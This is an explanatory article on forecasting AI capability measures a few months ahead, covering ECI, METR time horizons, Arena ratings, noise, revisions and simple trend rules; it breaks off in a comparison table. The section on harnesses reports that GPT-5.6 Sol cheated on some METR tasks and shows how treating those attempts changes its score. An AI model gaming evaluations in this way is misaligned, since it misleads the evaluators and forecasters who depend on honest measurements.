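# Forecasting AI capability metrics a few months ahead by extending recent trends

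## What monthly measures of AI progress are and what forecasters try to predict

Short-range forecasters of AI capability take the recent values of a measure of what AI models can do and extend them one to a few months ahead. Research institutes, AI companies and public leaderboards publish such measures. Most compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The measures differ a good deal in what they count, and a new model can break the record on one without changing another.

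### Five kinds of measure

A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of tasks it gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score describes only that model, so it does not change when a competitor releases a better one.

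The frontier score is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. It can stay level or rise, and it falls only when someone revises the scores. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads AutomationBench with 53.9%, so Fable 5.2 did not change the frontier score there. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 raised the best score among the models compared from 65.5%, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 69.9%.

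Single benchmarks wear out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the top scores come so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates models. The institute's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from many benchmarks together. The method gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fits all of them at once to the observed scores:

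$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Benchmarks of different difficulty distinguish models at different levels of capability. In Epoch AI's table of models up to 2025, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even when no single benchmark would distinguish each of them from models of similar capability.

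The index has an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, described below. The highest value is now 174, for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts that draws on Epoch AI's data. Older values can shift because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. A high value doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but when Hong (2026) tested them on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the institute's standard for an employee.

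METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR first records how long people take to do the tasks. A model then attempts each task, usually about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours, and it can fail at shorter tasks.

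The last value in Globaia's chart is about 17 hours, for April 2026, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was using then. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who extends the April figure first has to establish which set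 of tasks the next value will come from.

A rating from human votes has no answer key, so it reflects what voters like, which is not quite the same as what is correct. On Arena, a public website, people see the output of two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, turns these choices into one score per model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. The text board of Arena (2026) for 22 November is based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 1,527 points and had the same score a week later, with a margin of ±10, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the boards by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Its lead over the second model, Gemini 4 Argon, is 7 points, which on the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, means winning about 51 of every 100 contests between the two.

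### How a monthly value comes about

A monthly measure usually takes the value on the last day of the month. For a frontier score, that is the highest score so far, so a model that appears on the 2nd counts the same as one that appears on the 29th. This convention doesn't specify whether to date a score by the model's release or by the score's publication, and that choice can move a record into a different month.

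Few capability metrics are designed to be updated on a fixed schedule. METR says it will update its time horizons "periodically". In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg turns METR's results into a frontier series with one observation expected each month, the latest from April 2026. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI value only after the model has at least four benchmark results. Arena collects votes continuously, but a model needs enough votes before it appears on a leaderboard, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models and changes of method at irregular dates. Fable 5.2 joined the web-development board in the week it was announced and the text board the following week. A "monthly" series is therefore usually an irregular record of releases and tests divided into months, with the previous value repeated in months without new results.

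Anthropic publishes one of the few series with a figure for each month. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each its Claude models did every month. The share of the work that Claude "leads", meaning it takes a high-level request and does most of the task before a person approves the result, was 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26% from March to August 2026. This series measures the use of AI inside one company, and Claude itself helped make the ratings, so it is related to capability metrics but isn't one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends benchmarks that refresh every month with new questions, mainly because fixed tests leak into training data and saturate. Such benchmarks would also give forecasters a new result to predict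 each month.

### Three questions about the same numbers

A forecaster may want to predict a measure's value next month, such as the top rating on Arena's text board on 31 December. The answer is a number, so the forecast can be nearly right.

A threshold question asks for a probability instead of a value, such as the probability that the ECI frontier will reach 180 by the end of March. Suppose a forecaster expects 179.5, so answers "probably not", and the outcome is 180.1. An error of 0.6 points is excellent for a forecast of the value, but the forecaster was on the wrong side of the threshold question. Errors this small can put a forecaster on the wrong side when the frontier is near the threshold, while even quite large errors do no harm when it is far away.

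The third question, which company will lead on a given date, depends on the gap between companies and hardly at all on the general level of scores. At the end of November, Fable 5.2 led Arena's web-development board with 1,822 points, 2 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which was too close to say with confidence which model was better. But both are Anthropic models, and the best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,769 points, so predicting the leading company was much safer than predicting the leading model. On the text board, Google led Meta, the nearest rival company, by 15 points. A question of this kind has to specify the board as well as the date, and should specify how a tie is resolved.

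### Terms for making and judging a forecast

A point forecast is a single number. A range is a pair of numbers with a stated chance of containing the outcome. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about eight in ten should contain the true value. Lead time is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Statisticians often call this the forecast horizon, which is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon. The error at a lead time of one month is a poor guide to the error at twelve months.

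Forecasters can test a rule without waiting for new data by running a backtest. They apply the rule using only the data available at an earlier date, then compare its forecasts with what followed. Anthropic's monthly shares are enough for a very small backtest, for example of the persistence forecast, which predicts that next month's value will equal this month's.

| Month (2026) | Forecast | Outcome | Size of error |
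|---|---|---|---|
| June | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| July | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| August | 22 | 26 | 4 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, which here is (2 + 8 + 4) / 3, or about 4.7 percentage points. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which here is √((4 + 64 + 16) / 3), or about 5.3 points. Squaring gives the July miss extra weight. Errors of 0, 0 and 14 would have the same MAE, 4.7, but an RMSE of 8.1, so the RMSE is more useful to a forecaster for whom one big miss is worse than several small ones. Neither measure shows that the rule was too low every time, which is the most useful thing to know about it here. Three months are also far too few to judge any rule.

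### What decides whether a forecast comes close

Extending a trend works as long as the measure keeps improving at about the same rate. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has advanced linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. But the rate can change, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024.

A benchmark score can plateau because the models have stopped improving or because the benchmark has no tasks left that separate good models from better ones. Extending the earlier trend then gives a forecast that is too high. When a score is close to 100%, even a large gain in capability may barely raise it.

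Measurement noise is variation in a reported score that does not come from a change in the model's capability. IT之家 reported that Fable 5.2 had 1,838 points on Arena's web-development board in its first week. Two weeks later, after its votes had risen from 1,215 to 2,159, it had 1,822.

### Who forecasts, and why one month is unlike ten years

Research institutes forecast AI mostly from models and fitted trends, and Epoch AI describes the projection of its capability trend as a "naive forecast". Survey respondents give their own judgement. Traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability. Much forecasting effort goes into the distant question of when AI will match people at most work. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median answer to that question moved 13 years closer in a single year. One-month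 forecasts can be checked after a month, but Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

Theories of AI progress disagree mainly about whether it will keep its pace, slow down or speed itself up, but a forecaster could hold the wrong theory for a month without noticing. METR recently found that the scores of Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the ECI, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia gives the two rates as about 15 and about 29 points a year. At those rates, scores would differ by 140 points after ten years, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, but by only about 1.2 points after one month. That is less than the width of Epoch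 AI's 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, which runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Even in Epoch AI's simulations, where the data are clean, detecting a doubling of the pace takes two to three months.

Short-range forecasters have to worry about the exact level of the series, which long-range forecasters can mostly ignore. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A projection to 2036 depends almost entirely on the doubling time, but in a forecast of the next published value, a correction of that size would far exceed a month of growth, which is about 17% at METR's doubling time of 129 days.

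Release dates matter just as much. IT之家 reported that the best rating on Arena's text board was 1,507 in the first week of September. By mid-November it was 1,526. Two new Google models, Argon and Carbon, held the top two places, and no other company's model rated above 1,511. For a forecaster in September, knowing when Google would release them would have been more useful than any view about where AI will be in ten years.

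## Checking what the numbers contain: noise, revisions and changed tests

A published score depends on the model's ability, but also on the choice of questions, luck, the rules of the test and the date someone recorded it. These other factors hardly matter over several years of progress, but over one month their effect can easily exceed the change a forecaster is trying to predict, so it makes sense to check their size before fitting a trend.

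### Sampling error and repeated runs

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly. If the questions are an independent random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the score (roughly, how far it typically lies from the share the model would get on the whole pool) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a score within 3.5 points of the score on the full pool of questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The corrected top tier of FrontierMath has only 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so each problem is worth 2.3 points, and the standard error at 80% would be 6.1 points.

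Many tests carry less information than their number of questions suggests, because a model that gets one question right or wrong tends to do the same on similar questions. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight. To estimate the uncertainty in a model's time horizon, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon from each complete sample.

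Even fewer tasks matter for a frontier model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range the frontier passed through in 2025. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five research-engineering tasks at which Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

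The formula above applies to a pool of possible questions, while a forecaster usually wants to predict the next score on one fixed set. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats the score on the pool and the score on a fixed set as different quantities. Every model gets the same questions on a fixed set, so the choice of questions does not add new noise each month. Run-to-run variation still adds noise, because a model can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

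This variation is usually smaller than the formula implies. For example, a model might always solve 350 of 500 questions, never solve 50, and solve each of the other 100 half the time. It would average 80%, but only its results on the 100 uncertain questions would differ between runs, so the standard deviation of its score would be √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1.0 point, instead of the 1.8 the formula gives. Averaging eight runs would reduce that to about 0.35 points. More runs would not correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions.

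METR produced some evidence on repeated measurement when it switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the time horizons of five models on the same tasks, using both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
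| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The median change, ignoring its sign, is 17%, the same as a month of growth at METR's doubling time of 129 days. Some of this change is not luck, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because of how that software prompted them. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on its larger set of tasks, the results were much closer. The horizon for o3, for instance, went from 116 to 119 minutes. So 17% probably overestimates the run-to-run noise in a horizon, but the table shows how far a value can move while the model stays the same.

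### Why the best score tends to be too high

A frontier score, the highest score among all models, is biased upward even when each model's measured score is right on average. Suppose five models have the same true score, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The highest of the five will on average be 2.1 points above the true score, because taking the maximum picks out the luckiest model. With ten models the excess is 2.8 points. The bias shrinks when one model is well ahead of the others, because luck then rarely decides which comes first.

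In Epoch AI's 1 September 2026 edition of the ECI, the top four models were within 1.4 points of each other: Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). The uncertainty in each score corresponds to a standard deviation of a little under 2 points. If the four models were equally capable and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so the real bias is probably smaller.

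Because the frontier score is a running maximum, a lucky result stays in the series until another model beats it or someone revises it. The frontier can also rise just because more models take the test. In the example above, going from five equally good models to ten adds 0.7 points, even though the models are no better.

Selection can also happen before anyone compares models. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, a brief trade report, reports that the ECI now uses each model's strongest result across settings such as reasoning modes. If those results are noisy, the strongest will again tend to be too high. Developers may also publish only their most flattering scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this risk and says that the institute runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they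 are favourable.

A forecaster who wants to predict the published frontier score should not subtract this bias, because the future published score will contain it too. The bias matters for estimating true capability from the score. It also matters when a retest or revision is due, because a model that leads partly by luck will tend to lose points.

### Noise compared with a month of progress

The ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about 5.5 months of growth at the trend rate.

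METR's intervals are wider relative to the trend. On the current set of tasks, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower, a gap of 2.1 doublings, or about nine months of growth at one doubling every 129 days. METR's first set of tasks gave a wider interval for the same model, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or 3.5 doublings.

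Even these intervals leave out error in the human completion times, which is an important source of uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. When no human time is available, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 4. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction would lower the result for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complains that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

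With intervals this wide, it may seem surprising that anyone can see a trend. One reason is that models share many of their errors. If a question has a wrong answer key, two good models will both lose the point, and the difference between their scores stays the same. For two models with errors of standard deviation σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their difference is

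$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the errors in two ECI scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, a value used only for illustration, it would be 1.2 points.

The ECI's scale is a source of shared error. The two models that anchor it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes. If the fit stretched the scale by 10%, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, both about 12 points above GPT-5, would each gain about 1.2 points, but the gap between them would change by less than 0.1 points. Such stretching probably helps explain why intervals are wider further from the anchors. GPT-5.1, almost level with GPT-5, has an interval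 of only 2.3 points in the September edition.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's trend is visible over several years but gets lost in noise over shorter periods. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, whose intervals overlap although the later model is obviously better. But requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test for models that attempted the same tasks, because they share some of the error. A task-by-task comparison would separate the two more clearly. The overlap is also slight on METR's first set of tasks, where Epoch AI's copy of the results has intervals of 2.5 to 9.7 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.5 to 34.4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The essay's argument is stronger for models released a few weeks apart, whose true difference may be smaller than the errors they don't share.

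An error that affects all models equally does little harm to a forecast one month ahead. If every value is 1 point too high, the forecast and the outcome will both be 1 point too high. Errors specific to one model matter more, because the error changes when a new model takes the lead. Averaging over several months reduces this noise but makes the forecast slower to reflect real changes.

### Harnesses and rules about cheating

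The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses, the software that presents a task to a model, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two results on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

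ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the appropriate figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher figure may be more relevant to someone who plans to use OpenAI's own tools. A forecaster could build a consistent series with either, but switching from the lower to the higher would record a 37-point gain even though the model had not changed.

METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of its tasks. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

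| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last row is more than 4.5 doublings above the first, which is over a year and a half of growth at the 129-day rate. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol falls just short of Opus 4.6's 12 hours and the frontier stays where it was, but under either alternative it would have set a record by a wide margin.

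Less obvious testing choices can also affect scores. Costa cites research in which scores changed with the order of the questions or the reasoning mode, and other work in which identical answers received different scores when researchers replaced the language model marking them. A benchmark's name is therefore not enough to identify a series. Costa's notation labels each result with the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget, the judge and the date.

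### Revised values

Some numbers change after publication even though nobody has tested the model again. When Epoch AI refits the ECI, for example, a new result for one model can slightly change the values of others. The table compares two Epoch AI editions, one with data up to December 2025 and one dated 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Earlier edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
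| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | not listed | 155.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 152.9 | 151.7 |

The revisions are small compared with the intervals, but they change the frontier's recent history. In the earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro sets a record in November and December is flat. In the later one, GPT-5.2 Pro raises the frontier by 2.0 points in December. Even without GPT-5.2 Pro, December would now be a record month, because GPT-5.2 now scores above Gemini 3 Pro instead of below it. Not all the differences come from new test results, because the earlier analysis also included models from before 2023, though Epoch AI found that adding them hardly affected the rankings.

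Changes of scale are easier to notice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and explained why it has no natural scale. The predicted scores stay the same if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all divided by a constant and the slopes are multiplied by it. Two fits can therefore describe the data equally well with quite different numbers, unless someone fixes two points on the scale.

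On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 1.81 and GPT-5's is 2.65, a difference of 0.84. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's rate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, therefore converts to 13 ECI points a year, close to the current rate of 14. A forecaster can combine series from the two scales only after converting one of them in this way.

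Epoch AI says it may change the ECI's anchors again. Their exact meaning has already been somewhat unstable. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the value of 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, while the edition with data to December 2025 labels the model with 150 points "GPT-5 (high)".

The statistical method has changed as well. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the squared errors. For its September 2026 edition, Epoch AI still took the uncertainty from 500 bootstrap samples, which are refits to randomly resampled data. The method that Epoch AI now describes is Bayesian and produces a probability distribution for each capability. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. For an expected score μ on benchmark *b*, the standard deviation is

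$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

This has the same shape as the sampling-error formula, with most noise at 50% and little near 0% or 100%. But Epoch AI estimates σ from the scores themselves, so σ can also reflect differences between set-ups, or a model that is unusually good at one kind of task. Intervals from September and December may have been calculated differently, which matters to a forecaster comparing them.

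On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the software that fits its curves of success rate against task length. The software had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than the time horizon, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR says that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models. A 20% reduction is equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

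The horizon remains sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks in the real data make the curve shallow, and without them it can fall more steeply. Across the alternative methods METR considered reasonable, the result for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. With a doubling time of 129 days, that is about two and a half months of growth, so the next change of method could move the latest value by more than a month of progress would.

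### New versions of a test

When a publisher replaces a test, old and new scores may not belong in one series. The original top tier of FrontierMath had 50 problems, and the corrected version has 43. Epoch AI's revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, and all 20 remained in the new set, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without it solving any new problems. Flawed problems can also lower the highest score a model can reach.

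METR's move to its present set of tasks in January 2026 is better documented, because METR tested some models on both the old and new sets. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, though the two trends do not include exactly the same models.

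Mixing values from the two sets can produce a growth rate that neither set supports. On the first set, the horizon grew from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.1 in the three and a half months between their releases. On the second set, it grew from 214 minutes to 320, a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who combined GPT-5's value from the first set with Opus 4.5's value from the second would get a factor of 2.3.

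Costa tried to estimate the conversion between the two sets using seven systems with a value on each. The fit is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

If the slope β were 1, multiplying by the same constant would convert every old value into a new one, and growth rates would stay the same. Costa finds a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old set corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

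This is thin evidence from a single-author preprint. Costa calculates that with seven systems, a departure from 1 must be about 0.25 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and that reliably detecting a departure of 0.10 would take about 31 systems. The result also seems to depend on old models. METR's announcement lists seven models with both values, and fitting the same line to its rounded figures gives a slope of about 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to 1.03, and the five remaining models, all from 2025, average 23% higher on the new set. A simple multiplication may be good enough for recent models, but it isn't a safe assumption for a trend fitted back to 2023.

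A conversion between tests can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 1.312 for plain percentages, 1.984 for their logarithms and 0.976 for their log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Only the log-odds slope is close to 1, as it would be if changing the test shifted every model's score by the same amount, and with six models that could easily be chance.

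Two series that agree may not confirm each other independently, because they may share tasks or methods. In the record Costa assembled, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's current programme. These results share tasks and a fitting method, so a mistake in either would affect many of them at once.

### Results that arrive late

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. A forecaster working at the end of April would have seen Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as the record, although METR had already tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements may appear some time after a model's release and that it may skip some models.

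ECI scores can also be delayed. Under Epoch AI's current rules, a model needs four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's scale. A very strong model may score above 90% on many of the older benchmarks, so its ECI score may not be available until there are results on harder tests.

Adding a model's late result can raise the frontier for a past month or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it unless the addition also changes other values. The last few months of a frontier series are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and a trend fitted to them may be too flat.

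Delays and revisions can both make a backtest misleading. The September edition puts the ECI frontier at 155.1 at the end of both December 2025 and January 2026, so a backtest using only that edition would show zero error for a persistence forecast of the January value. But that backtest uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time. The highest value in the earlier edition was 154.0, and a forecaster starting from it would have missed the September figure by 1.1 points, almost a full month of growth at the trend rate.

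### A checklist before extending a series

1. Fix the version of the test. Write down the benchmark edition, the harness, the model's settings and the rule for cheating, and note whether the score comes from the developer or an independent evaluator.
2. Save the vintage, meaning a dated copy of the whole table with its intervals. The live page may show different values next month, and a copy of the top score alone won't reveal whether other models have moved.
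3. Record two dates for every value: when the model came out and when the score became public. The release date is useful for studying progress, but a backtest may only use scores that were already public on the date of the forecast.
4. Mark every change of version or method. If enough models have scores on both sides, estimate a conversion from them and widen the range to allow for its error. Otherwise start a new series.
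5. Decide in advance which published value will settle the forecast, for example the one on the live page at noon on the last day of the month. A correction that appears a week later then can't turn a good forecast into a bad one.

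## Simple forecasting rules and how their errors grow

Once all the values in a series come from one version of a test, a forecaster needs a rule for turning them into a forecast. The common rules take a few lines in a spreadsheet and differ mainly in how much weight they give to old values and whether they project past growth forward.

### Six rules applied to one series

Suppose a test gets new questions every month, and the best score in each of six consecutive months is 40, 43, 42, 46, 45 and 48 points. Unlike a frontier score, this series can fall, because the questions change. In the formulas below, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the past values, *h* is the lead time in months and *ŷ* is the forecast.

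The historical mean is the average of all past values:

$$\hat y_{n+h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} y_t$$

Here the rule gives 44, below all of the last three scores. It suits a series that fluctuates around a fixed level.

The persistence forecast repeats the latest value, 48:

$$\hat y_{n+h} = y_n$$

Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes the historical mean and persistence as opposite extremes, because the mean weights all past values equally and persistence uses only the latest one. Persistence is the best possible forecast for a random walk without drift, a series whose changes are independent and average zero.

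Simple exponential smoothing lies between the two. The forecaster keeps an estimate ℓ of the current level, and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n$$

The weight α is between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the latest score counts for half of the estimate, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. Starting from a level of 40, the estimate reaches 46.2 after the sixth score. With a weight of 1, the rule is the same as persistence, as OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* notes.

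None of these rules predicts any growth. The drift forecast adds the average past change for each month ahead:

$$\hat y_{n+h} = y_n + h\,\frac{y_n - y_1}{n-1}$$

The example rose by 8 points in five months, or 1.6 a month, so the forecast for next month is 49.6. *Introduction to Forecasting* points out that this method extends the straight line through the first and last values. The values in between have no effect, and one unusual score at either end can distort the slope.

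A fitted linear trend uses all the values. It is the line with the smallest squared distances from them:

$$\hat y_{n+h} = a + b\,(n+h)$$

In the example, the slope *b* is 1.43 and the forecast is 49.0. The forecast continues from the end of the fitted line, at 47.6, instead of from the latest score of 48. It therefore assumes that the next score will return to the line, even if the latest score is far from it. This makes the forecast more accurate if the latest score was a fluke and less accurate if it was a real advance.

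The damped trend keeps an estimate of the slope as well as the level, and shrinks the slope with every month ahead. Each new value first produces an error *e*, the difference between the value and last month's forecast of it, and the forecaster uses the error to correct both estimates:

$$e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1} - \varphi b_{t-1}$$

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varphi b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = \varphi b_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

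$$\hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n + (\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^h)\,b_n$$

The damping factor φ, set a little below 1, shrinks the forecast slope each month. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1, φ = 0.9, a starting level of 40 and a starting slope of 1.6, the example ends with a level of 47.3 and a slope of 1.12. The forecast for next month is 48.3. Forecasts for later months never exceed 57.4, because the powers of 0.9 that multiply the slope add up to at most 9. With φ = 1, the slope would not shrink, and the rule would be Holt's linear trend.

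| Rule | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Persistence | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Exponential smoothing | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Drift | 49.6 | 52.8 | 67.2 |
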